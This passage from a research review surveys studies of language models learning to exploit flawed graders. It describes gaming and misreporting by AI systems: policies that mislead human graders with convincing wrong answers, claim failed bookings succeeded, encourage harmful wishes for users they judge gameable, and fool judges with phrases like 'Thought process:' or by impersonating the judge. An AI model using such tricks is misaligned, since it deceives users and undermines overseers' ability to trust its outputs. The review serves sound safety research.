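The researchers also trained policies on the true reward, which was given only for right answers or programs that passed every test. People then graded answers to a random 160 of the 250 questions. This time correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the proxies. On the reading task, the arguments were often unconvincing and left people unsure, which makes sense because the reward didn't depend on the arguments. On the programming task,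 people's confidence became a better predictor of whether the program worked.

The control trained on the true reward did not mislead people, so reinforcement learning does not make answers misleading regardless of what it rewards. The control also shows that the training setup could teach a model to answer correctly when correct answers were rewarded. The problem therefore lies somewhere in the proxy rewards. But the true reward differs from the reading proxies in more than one way, and this control does not show which difference mattered.

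### A dispute about the reading task

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that the policy had seen only the opening of each passage, about 480 tokens. Using GPT-4o to judge the shortened passages, they estimated that 86% to 88% did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the passage at all. When neither the policy nor the reward model had the information needed to answer, the policy could raise its reward only by making its answers sound right.

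Chandna and colleagues used the general reward and reproduced the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. Their trained policies chose the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1 8B, asked the policy to reason before answering, and marked which quotations came from the passage. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%.

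The critics attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text, but that can't be the whole explanation. When they cut the passages again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as reward rose. They reran only one of the three setups and did no human grading. In programming, they found milder flaws: about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may favor dense code. They said they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming result.

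The original team replied that they had deliberately built flawed reward models to represent flawed supervision, and had never rewarded or demonstrated deception. They said that many developers shorten inputs, and that they had withheld the passage because a person short of time can't check a long article. This fairly describes some real graders, but the people in their own study had the passage, so the reward model had less information than the graders it stood for. The paper also presents the pipeline as standard RLHF and doesn't mention the missing text.

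The programming result therefore deserves more weight than the two reading results, which show an extreme case where the training signal depends on the truth only by accident. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. The best-known case is the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

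### Whether the policy was stronger than its graders

The policy in this study was not clearly stronger than its supervisors, although people often cite the study as an example of a strong model misleading a weaker supervisor. The starting reading model answered about 52% of two-choice questions correctly, which is hardly better than guessing, while its human graders judged its answers correctly about 57% to 59% of the time. The programming model solved roughly a third of its problems, and the students judged about 69% of its programs correctly. This comparison is loose because solving and judging are different skills, but nothing suggests that the model detected the errors in its wrong programs.

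The graders were weak supervisors because they had only three or ten minutes to grade. During training, two reward models that couldn't see the passage and a script that ran two tests stood in for them. Companies collect feedback in a similar way, so the study is a reasonable test of rushed supervision, but a poor test of supervision by people who couldn't judge the work even with unlimited time.

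Experiments with small models might also overstate the problem. When a model's honest attempts usually fail, it gains the most from an answer style that graders accept, as the break-even calculation showed, so a model that could solve the problems would gain less. But a more capable model could also write more convincing wrong answers, and this experiment doesn't show which effect is larger.

### Training on users' approval

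Paid graders try to find the right answer, but users who click a thumbs-up button have no duty to do so. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when users' clicks become the reward. The experiments simulated the users, usually with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was also the model trained as the policy. The training method, KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), makes replies with a thumbs-up more likely and replies with a thumbs-down less likely. Each round used conversations with the latest version of the policy, so the feedback responded to what the policy had learned in the round before.

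The policy became worse within a few rounds in all four kinds of conversation. In therapy-like chats, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When users asked about politics, it agreed with their views however extreme they were. When users were unsure about doing something harmful, it played down the consequences. In the last setting, it tried to book travel with a tool that always failed, and users couldn't see the failure. Admitting the error tended to get a thumbs-down, so the policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk users out of the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had happened.

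In the next experiment, most of the therapy users gave good feedback, and only some, called "gameable", would reward encouragement of a harmful wish. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes and give everyone else proper advice. It recognized gameable users from cues in their background, even when the background didn't describe them as gullible.

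The earlier calculation for question-tied errors implies that a behavior rewarded in only 2% of cases should disappear, but it assumes that every update affects all cases equally. A policy that can tell the cases apart can keep the behavior in that 2% and avoid the penalty elsewhere.

This targeting also makes the harmful behavior hard to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity often showed no change after training, and with 2% gameable users the scores matched the original model's. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training set, improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behavior. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the policy from lying about completed bookings, but the policy learned to steer users away from booking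 instead, which is harder to spot.

Williams and colleagues wrote the prompts that made the simulated users reward harmful replies, so the experiment shows how training responds to such feedback but doesn't measure how often real people give it. They call the setting with harmful advice unrealistic. The harmful behavior also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small model. The researchers didn't test real users, partly for ethical reasons, and cited the human study by Wen and colleagues as support. Carroll, who co-led the user-feedback study, later co-wrote the critique of Wen and colleagues' work.

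### Later studies with people

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained a shopping assistant on simulated feedback and then tested it on 200 people. The assistant could see the features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. The simulated customer, Llama-3.1-70B, was a much larger model than the assistant, Llama-3-8B, so the supervisor was weak only in having less information about the products. One version of the assistant learned from ratings the simulated customer gave straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings it gave after finding out whether the purchase met the requirement.

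| What people reported or did | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A purchase scores −1 if it lacks the feature the customer needed, and no purchase scores 0. The two assistants got almost the same immediate rating, so a developer who looked only at that rating would have no reason to prefer either. This result is clearer than the reading task's, because the assistant always had the information it needed to be honest. But the people never tried the assistant as it was before training, so the evidence that immediate ratings made it worse comes only from the simulations, where satisfaction rose steadily while usefulness fell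 below zero. *Machine Bullshit*, a 2025 study that used a similar shopping task, found that RLHF raised the share of top ratings to over 80%, and also the frequency of empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that are true but misleading.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked about politics with a model that tried to change their minds, and reported their views before and after. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. At each turn the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. For open Llama models, this increased the shift in opinion by 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and cut the share of accurate claims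 by 2.22 percentage points. Fine-tuning the same models on the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect on persuasion and raised accuracy by 4.89 percentage points.

The inaccuracy was probably a side effect of making more factual claims. Replies with more claims were more persuasive, but models that made more claims got more of them wrong. Telling a model to fabricate information led to more false claims but didn't make its replies more persuasive. This shows that a reward learned from people's reactions can favor less accurate replies even when the inaccuracy itself doesn't persuade anyone. Since the goal was to persuade, the drop in accuracy isn't a failure of supervision in the way a wrong program is.

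A smaller experiment on persuasion found nearly the opposite. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 Americans read texts from an 8-billion-parameter model at different stages of training. Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased the change in attitude by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of arguments, ranked by how much they had changed people's minds, added only 0.03. The rankings were fixed before training, and the last stage was short and used a very low learning rate, so the model had little chance to explore what works on people. The result therefore doesn't conflict much with the larger study.

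### What human grading can and can't establish

A language-model judge may have weaknesses that no person shares. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical criminal trials, with a larger Qwen model as the juror and the change in the juror's belief as the reward. Against a skeptical juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The experiment had no human jurors, so we can't know whether people would have believed any of them. In the programming experiment, a policy trained only against a two-test script produced code that also got past tests written by people, so it had learned to exploit a flaw that people share.

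Experiments that use only models, however, allow tests that are impractical with people. Wei and colleagues asked the prosecutor model at several points in training whether its own fabricated claims were true. It became worse at recognizing the fabrications even as they became more obvious. Some of the increase in false claims therefore came from the model losing track of the evidence, and the increase does not by itself show an intention to deceive. The studies with human graders did not test for this, so calling their models' answers "misleading" should mean only that people believed them.

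It is also unclear why people were misled in the human studies. Wen and colleagues didn't vary their graders' skill or time, so we can't tell whether an expert, or the same person with an hour, would have caught the errors. The starting model was also a poor writer, so part of the effect may have come from training it to argue coherently. Better writing can't explain the whole effect, because it should also have won more approval for right answers, and by the calculation above it hardly did. People can also be misled by a model without such training. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), quiz takers' accuracy fell by about 15 points when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was instructed to argue for wrong answers.

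A large number of participants can also make the results look more certain than they are. The studies of the reading, programming and shopping tasks compared one trained model per condition, and two training runs with the same reward can produce models that behave differently. Hiring more graders would show more precisely how people respond to those particular models, but only repeated training runs would show how reliably the reward produces models like them.

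## Which grader errors a policy learns to use

Nobody can list a person's grading errors in advance, so researchers can't easily test with human graders which kinds of error a policy will learn to use. Programs and model judges are easier to study because researchers can plant a known error in a program, or measure a judge's errors before training, and then see whether the policy learns to use them.

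### Rewards flipped at random

The simplest experiment flips some of the rewards at random. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, did this while training Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems. The untrained model solved about 5% of MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems. Flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered the trained model's best score only from 75.9% to 72.0%, but flipping half made training collapse.

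These scores make training look more tolerant of noise than it is, because most of the gain didn't depend on correctness. In another run, Lv and colleagues never checked the answers and only rewarded phrases such as "first, I need to". The model still reached 70.2%, before its reasoning became so long that it ran out of space to answer. Training with clean rewards scored about 6 points higher, and flipping 40% of those rewards lost about 4 of those 6 points.

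MATH-500 may also be a poor test for Qwen models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which Gupta and Joshi cite, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, and the model reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%, which suggests that the Qwen model had seen many of the problems in pretraining. The study then trained the Qwen model on newly generated calculations that it couldn't have seen. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, improved little or erratically with random ones, and collapsed with inverted ones. Lv and colleagues used the general version, Qwen2.5-7B, so it isn't clear how far earlier exposure to the problems affects their numbers.

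Other models tolerated less noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 30% of the questions, and it had also done much worse than Qwen with clean rewards. They conclude that only models with strong reasoning ability from pretraining are robust to noise. But they compared three models from two families, so they can't rule out some other difference between the families.

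On short Python problems, Plesner and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole groups of answers and found a similar tolerance. Their Qwen3 8B policy began with a score of 0.49 and reached 0.89 with clean rewards. Late in training, its score was within 1 point of the clean-reward score with up to 20% of groups flipped, 2 points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. The test had only 90 problems, and the data are compatible with a loss of nearly 3 points at 20%.

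The errors of real checkers are less random than these flips. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, had a small Qwen model write eight answers to each of about 25,000 mathematics problems and graded them with simple rule-based checkers. Errors on answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, so eight answers gave about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Errors over fractions, square roots and symbolic expressions clustered strongly, while errors over units hardly clustered. Some of the clustering may only reflect differences in question difficulty, which Xin didn't separate out. Clustered rejections are probably among the less harmful errors, because the policy learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same reward.

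### Errors planted in an arithmetic checker

Egashira and colleagues planted errors that, unlike random ones, depend on what the answer looks like. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can work out the exact result, so they could track the true reward throughout training. Both models got about 20% of the problems right at the start. The researchers changed the checker in one way at a time, trained for 500 steps, and tested each model on 500 new problems:

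| Change to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
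| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a delay, the true reward rises more slowly but ends up close to the level it would reach with a perfect checker. In a plateau, it stops rising too early, and in a collapse, it falls. A delay can still lower the final reward if training ends on schedule. For example, when the checker rejected half of OLMo3-7B's correct answers, the model finished 13 points lower than it would have with a perfect checker.

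Even severe false negatives only delayed learning. In the most extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly every correct answer. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then learned arithmetic. A policy can only recover this way if the checker accepts some way of writing the correct answer. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a checker rejected everything in one subject, the policy would have nothing to learn from in that subject.

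The false positives did more damage, in two ways. With "Certainly", the policy learned to open its answers with the word and then do the sum as before. Soon nearly every answer earned full reward, so the policy's accuracy stopped improving. With "python", the policy learned to write something that looked like a program and then make up its output. For the sum above, one answer gave −33.054 as the program's result, but the correct result is 79.637. Training made this style more common until the policy hardly ever did the arithmetic correctly.

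### Why the two words had different effects

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues defined the *conditional advantage* of a trigger, meaning the word or feature that makes the checker accept an answer. They took the advantage $A^*$ that each answer would have had under a perfect checker, and averaged it over the set $S_t$ of answers containing the trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

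It is positive if answers containing the trigger are more often right than other answers to the same question, and negative if they are more often wrong. They then planted about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, one per training run. The untrained model already wrote each phrase in 5% to 15% of its answers. Four of the runs with OLMo3-7B illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of untrained answers with the phrase | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
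|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus, because the policy could use them and still solve the problem. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common, but mostly did no harm if they were rare. Rewarding "reason step by" taught the policy to repeat its instructions over and over without answering, whereas rewarding "let me verify" left it giving right answers without the phrase.

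The last result is surprising because the checker accepted "let me verify" every time, so the phrase always earned at least as much reward as an honest attempt. The policy probably dropped it because the changes that improved its arithmetic also made it less likely to write the kind of answer in which the phrase appeared. A policy can therefore leave a well-rewarded error unused if it learns something else first. Each phrase had only one training run, and 18 of the runs stopped early, so the experiment is better evidence for the overall pattern than for any exact threshold.

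### Starting error rates as a poor guide

In these experiments, a grader's error rates on the untrained model's answers gave little warning of how training would end, though developers would normally check a grader this way. The "python" checker produced the worst outcome, although its false-positive rate was very low at first because the untrained models seldom wrote the word. The researchers also halved the range of wrong answers that another checker accepted, so that it allowed errors only above the right value or only below it. This lowered the starting false-positive rate, but training ended worse, especially for OLMo3-7B. The policy probably learned to overestimate or underestimate on purpose, which accepting errors on both sides had not encouraged.

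The same checker error can also affect models differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so that loophole had no effect on it. But it collapsed when the checker accepted nearly right answers, an error that only made the other models plateau. It could already get close to the right answer, so the reward did little to push it closer.

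The trigger's reliability also matters. When the checker accepted "python" answers 80% of the time instead of always, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. The Qwen run at first lost accuracy, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the word, plausibly because the trick was below its break-even point. With an otherwise perfect checker, a trick that works half the time earns less reward on average than trying to answer correctly once the policy gets more than half of its answers right, and these policies were on their way to about 90%.

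The three outcomes recurred with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, so the study is better replicated than most in the area. Its main weakness is that the researchers invented the errors, so it can't show how often real graders make errors like these.

### Phrases that fool real judges

Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Zhao and colleagues gave judges a single symbol, or an opening such as "Thought process:", in place of an answer. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted these non-answers 80.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 66.8% of the time. OpenAI's models accepted them less often, at 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1. When the researchers trained a policy against a judge with this weakness, 94% of its outputs became "Thought Process:" and nothing else.

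A weakness in the judge doesn't always lead to this. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, only 5 of 10 training runs against a yes-or-no judge collapsed on mathematics problems, mostly into empty outputs. A more accurate judge isn't necessarily safer. Researchers tested a small DeepSeek model as a judge, along with a more accurate version that they had fine-tuned. The original often accepted nonsense in tests, but the policy exploited only the fine-tuned version.

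### Predicting which loophole comes first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that such tests measure only half of what matters. Training can reinforce a bad answer only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. They call the product of the two rates the pattern's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is how often the starting policy writes the pattern and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. Exposure times the 256 answers in each training step gives the expected number of rewards per step. In one of the paper's runs, the policy wrote a lone "{" in 2.5% of its answers and the judge accepted it 69% of the time, for 4.3 rewards per step. The policy wrote "Thought process:" in 0.7% of its answers and the judge accepted it 86% of the time, for 1.5 rewards per step. The policy exploited "{" first, even though the judge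 accepted "Thought process:" more often.

Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced the 14 patterns they studied unprompted, with matches in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers. Before reinforcement learning, they therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They prepared three versions of the policy and rotated the shares, so that every pattern had each share once. The same judge, with the same weaknesses, therefore graded policies that had been trained to use each pattern to different degrees.

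Lyu and colleagues measured how often each of seven judges accepted each pattern on 471 problems, and recorded their own predictions before training. The judges ranged from 0.5 to 35 billion parameters. During training, the judge's verdict was the only reward, while a rule-based checker hidden from the policy recorded which answers were right. The study counted a pattern as exploited once the rate of wrong answers that used it and were accepted had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

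The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure, which is the pattern's false-positive rate multiplied by how often the policy wrote it. The first pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs, and was the one the policy wrote most often in only 2. In 5 runs, it ranked highest on neither measure.

The 12 runs came from only three starting policies, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent runs would be. The false-positive rate alone was nearly as good as exposure at separating the patterns the policy exploited from those it didn't. For a random pair of one exploited and one unexploited pattern, exposure ranks the exploited one higher 97% of the time, and the false-positive rate does so 94% of the time. Exposure was clearly better at identifying which pattern the policy exploited first.

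Lyu and colleagues then ran a more demanding test. They seeded only two patterns in each policy, together making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. In all six runs, each from a different starting policy, exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first, and exploitation began within the predicted range of steps. In four more runs, they blocked one pattern with a rule, as a developer might patch a known flaw, but the policy found another loophole every time. Exposure correctly predicted that loophole in three of these runs, and the false-positive rate predicted it in none.

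Exposure also predicts roughly when exploitation will start. Across the main runs, doubling exposure halved the number of steps before exploitation started. The fitted curve gives about 138 steps for an exposure of 2 rewards per step and 67 for an exposure of 4.

The pattern that spreads first may not last. In three of the four runs that paired a common pattern with one the judge accepted more often, the more accepted pattern later replaced the common one. At the start, a group contains mostly honest attempts, and the pattern that collects the most rewards spreads. Once that pattern fills the group, its attempts compete only with each other. Another pattern can then gain on it only if the judge accepts that other pattern more often and the policy still sometimes writes it.

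Three control runs with no seeded patterns and the most vulnerable judge showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Their exposure predicts this, since even a judge that accepted all 14 patterns would have given the unseeded policy fewer than 0.03 rewards per step. But the fitted curve, extended far beyond the data, would put the start of exploitation at about 10,000 steps for that exposure, so the controls are weak evidence about much longer training.

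### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues trained on a hard set of problems, which the untrained policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts, and an easy set, which it had solved in five to seven. In 7 of 12 pairs of runs that used the same judge and starting policy, the policy exploited a pattern on the hard set only. It never exploited one on the easy set, even when exposure reached 9.4, although an exposure of 1.9 was enough on the hard set.

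The judges weren't more gullible about hard problems. They accepted 14.7% of the patterned answers on both sets. The difference came from how GRPO compares answers within a group. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

When the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, that answer gets a normalized reward of 2.47 (or 2.65 if the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by eight instead of seven). When it accepts six, each accepted answer gets 0.54. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones, so an answer that fooled the judge counted for about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one.

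As in the break-even calculation, a trick spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. This explains the one wrong prediction among the four runs with a blocked pattern. In that run, the pattern with the highest exposure was a fake system message. The judge accepted it 30% of the time and accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall, so the message had almost no advantage and didn't spread. A score that combined exposure with this comparison of acceptance rates separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure alone.

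The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, so the two sets may differ in more than difficulty. The researchers found the same gap in acceptance among problems from a single source, but they didn't train on a single-source set.

### Errors tied to the question

Gupta and Joshi conclude in their review that a policy usually can't learn a general trick from errors tied to particular questions, such as a wrong entry in an answer key, and that accuracy then declines gradually or hardly at all. In one study they cite, incomplete tests for Python problems accepted some wrong programs. This raised training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on new problems was almost the same, and the share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 800 steps. Similarly, in the small multiplication network, wrong answers that were accepted for only one question mostly disappeared.

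Wrong answer keys do more harm when they match mistakes that the model already tends to make. Earlier researchers had replaced a dataset's answer key with answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had been marked wrong, and found that the same model learned nearly as well from this key as from the correct one. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked these "wrong" answers and found that at least 16% were right. Some problems had several valid answers and the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent form.

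Removing these left 12,769 problems with wrong keys. A model trained on them scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on three sets of competition problems than one trained on correct keys. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, and with several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than the untrained model. It also earned more than twice as much reward in training as the model with correct keys, because the wrong keys held the answers it already tended to give. The model was learning to repeat its own mistakes, which is closer to copying than to exploiting. The drop in score grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong to 9.8 when all were.

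Human mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a public dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Five models scored 5 to 12 points lower after training on the original examples than after training on corrected ones.

Zhu and Kang present their results as a refutation of the claim that reinforcement learning tolerates noise. They object that random flips are a poor model of real errors, because a rule-based checker with a wrong key makes the same mistake every time. The objection is fair, but the two sides' numbers differ less than their conclusions. Flipping 40% of the questions lowered the accuracy of Lv and colleagues' model on MATH-500 by about 4 points, and making half the keys wrong lowered that of Zhu and Kang's model by a little over 3. Neither kind of error caused a collapse like the one a single word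 caused in the arithmetic experiments.

### Small models and crude tricks

Gupta and Joshi warn that several central results in this field come from a single random seed, or from one policy trained against one judge. With the judge that collapsed 5 of 10 runs, a researcher who trained only once could have reported either outcome. Of the 46 studies they reviewed that train a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Few policies had more than 32 billion parameters, and most tasks were mathematical. Qwen models may be unusually quick to exploit graders. In one of the reviewed studies, researchers first trained six models on examples of which 1.2% showed cheating. Two of them, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while a Llama model of similar size cheated little or not at all.

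That study is also relevant to whether it is realistic to seed training data with cheating, as Lyu and colleagues did. Language models often learn from the outputs of other models, so a small share of cheating could enter their training data by accident. Two of that study's eight models also learned to cheat without any examples, in a setting where they could overwrite the program that tested them. Lyu and colleagues studied a single 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems with whole-number answers, and they don't claim that their seeding imitates how cheating arises.

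The largest gap is between these tricks and the errors that mislead people. No human reviewer would accept a lone bracket as the answer to a math problem, but policies have misled human graders with invented statistics and with programs that passed simple tests. A short program can count how often a policy writes a lone bracket, so that trick's exposure is easy to calculate. A persuasive wrong argument has no fixed form to count, and it may be convincing only on the question it was written for. Nobody has yet shown how to measure its exposure before training.

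## Whether the capability gap or the grader's own quality matters more

Exploitation requires the policy to write a flawed answer and the grader to accept it. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) names two accounts of which model matters more, the gap account and the judge account. On the gap account, exploitation worsens as the policy becomes more capable relative to its grader. On the judge account, it depends on how well the grader separates right answers from wrong ones, and the policy's strength matters little.

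The answer matters to a company that keeps the same graders while its models improve. If the capability gap matters more, training becomes more dangerous with each new model, even if the graders are as careful as before. If the graders' own quality matters more, a more capable model adds no danger by itself, and the company can measure its graders and improve them.

Most experiments can't separate the effect of the capability gap from that of the grader's quality, because they compare a strong judge with a weak one while training the same policy. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter (7B) judge with a 3B judge lowers grading quality and widens the gap. Separating the two effects requires a crossed design, which trains several policies against each of several judges.

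### The case for the gap account

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model oversight as a game between an overseer and an attacker who tries to get something past it. Each model has two Elo ratings, the kind of skill score that chess players use, one for each role. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and the attacker's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

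$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer rated 400 points below the attacker wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues had language models play four such games. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a flaw the attacker has planted in a program, and in Wargames it tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping. The researchers estimated how often oversight would succeed if the attacker were 400 points stronger in general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena ratings. They allowed intermediate steps, in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. The estimated success rates were 51.7% for Debate, where a judge who guesses wins half the time, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The rates generally fell as the gap grew.

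These numbers seem to support the gap account, but the fitted model allows for both accounts. It makes each rating a straight line in general ability, at least over the range where more ability helps. If $g_G$ and $g_H$ are the general abilities of overseer and attacker, and $m_G$ and $m_H$ are the slopes of their lines, then

$$E_G - E_H = c + m_G\,g_G - m_H\,g_H$$

where $c$ is a constant. The outcome depends on the gap alone only if the slopes are equal. If $m_H$ is zero, the attacker's strength makes no difference, which is the judge account.

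In Debate and Wargames, stronger models were better overseers but hardly better attackers. In Mafia they improved in both roles, and faster as overseers. Attackers gained more than overseers only in Backdoor Code, mostly because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors escaped detection no more often than those of weaker models. The attackers were following prompts and had not trained against an overseer, so they had not learned its particular weaknesses.

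In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy against a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. The task was competition mathematics with known answers, and the researchers used those answers only for measurement. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems. The policy's accuracy started slightly lower but soon passed the judge's.

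The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for a policy trained on the correct answers, and then fell while its reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts became less and less related to correctness. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained commentary that impersonated the judge or another participant. When the researchers weakened the judge further by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, the policy exploited it sooner.

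Kenton and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether the capability gap or the judge's own quality matters more. They always started from the same policy, so weakening the judge both widened the gap and worsened the grading, and both accounts predict the result. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that the problem "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy", which Wang quotes as a statement of the gap account.

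Their main result fits the judge account somewhat better. In debate training, the policy also plays a critic, who writes a short argument against each solution before the judge decides. The judge's verdicts then stayed accurate for much longer. The policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up, which closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on correct answers. That gain is only 2 points and comes from comparing a few runs with somewhat different settings, but the judge's verdicts were clearly steadier. The judge was the same model as before, and it graded better because it had better information. Without a word limit, however, critics won nearly every time by writing long critiques that swayed the judge.

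A model can exploit its grader's errors without a capability gap between them. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts about their answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with the models' reasoning suppressed. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%. The wrong answers also fooled judges from other model families, and a panel of three judges that had to agree unanimously still accepted 55% of them. Zhou notes that the difference between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the model's error rate, which was 80% here. By that measure, a stronger model has fewer opportunities to exploit its judge because fewer of its answers are wrong.

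### Two policies and eight judges

Wang's study is the most direct test so far. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5B and 1.5B parameters, briefly fine-tuned on worked solutions. They then solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out GSM8K problems, respectively. The judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and had between 0.6B and 8B parameters. Each judge was given a problem and a solution, without the answer key, and asked if the final answer was correct. The reward reflected how much more likely the judge was to answer "Yes" than "No". Wang trained 12 pairings of policy and judge with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, with two to four runs each.

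The study measures the quality of a judge by its AUC, the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. Wang calculated it before training, on each policy's own answers. To measure exploitation, Wang set a threshold at which the judge initially accepted 80% of the policy's right answers, and then tracked its false-positive rate at that threshold:

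$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1-\text{FPR}_0}$$

$\text{FPR}_0$ is the rate before training, so $h$ is, in effect, the share of initially rejected wrong answers that the policy has learned to get accepted. For example, the 7B Qwen judge accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at the start and 47% near step 150, so $h$ was about 0.37. Wang uses the average of $h$ over steps 101 to 150, called the plateau, as a measure of how much the policy exploits the judge.

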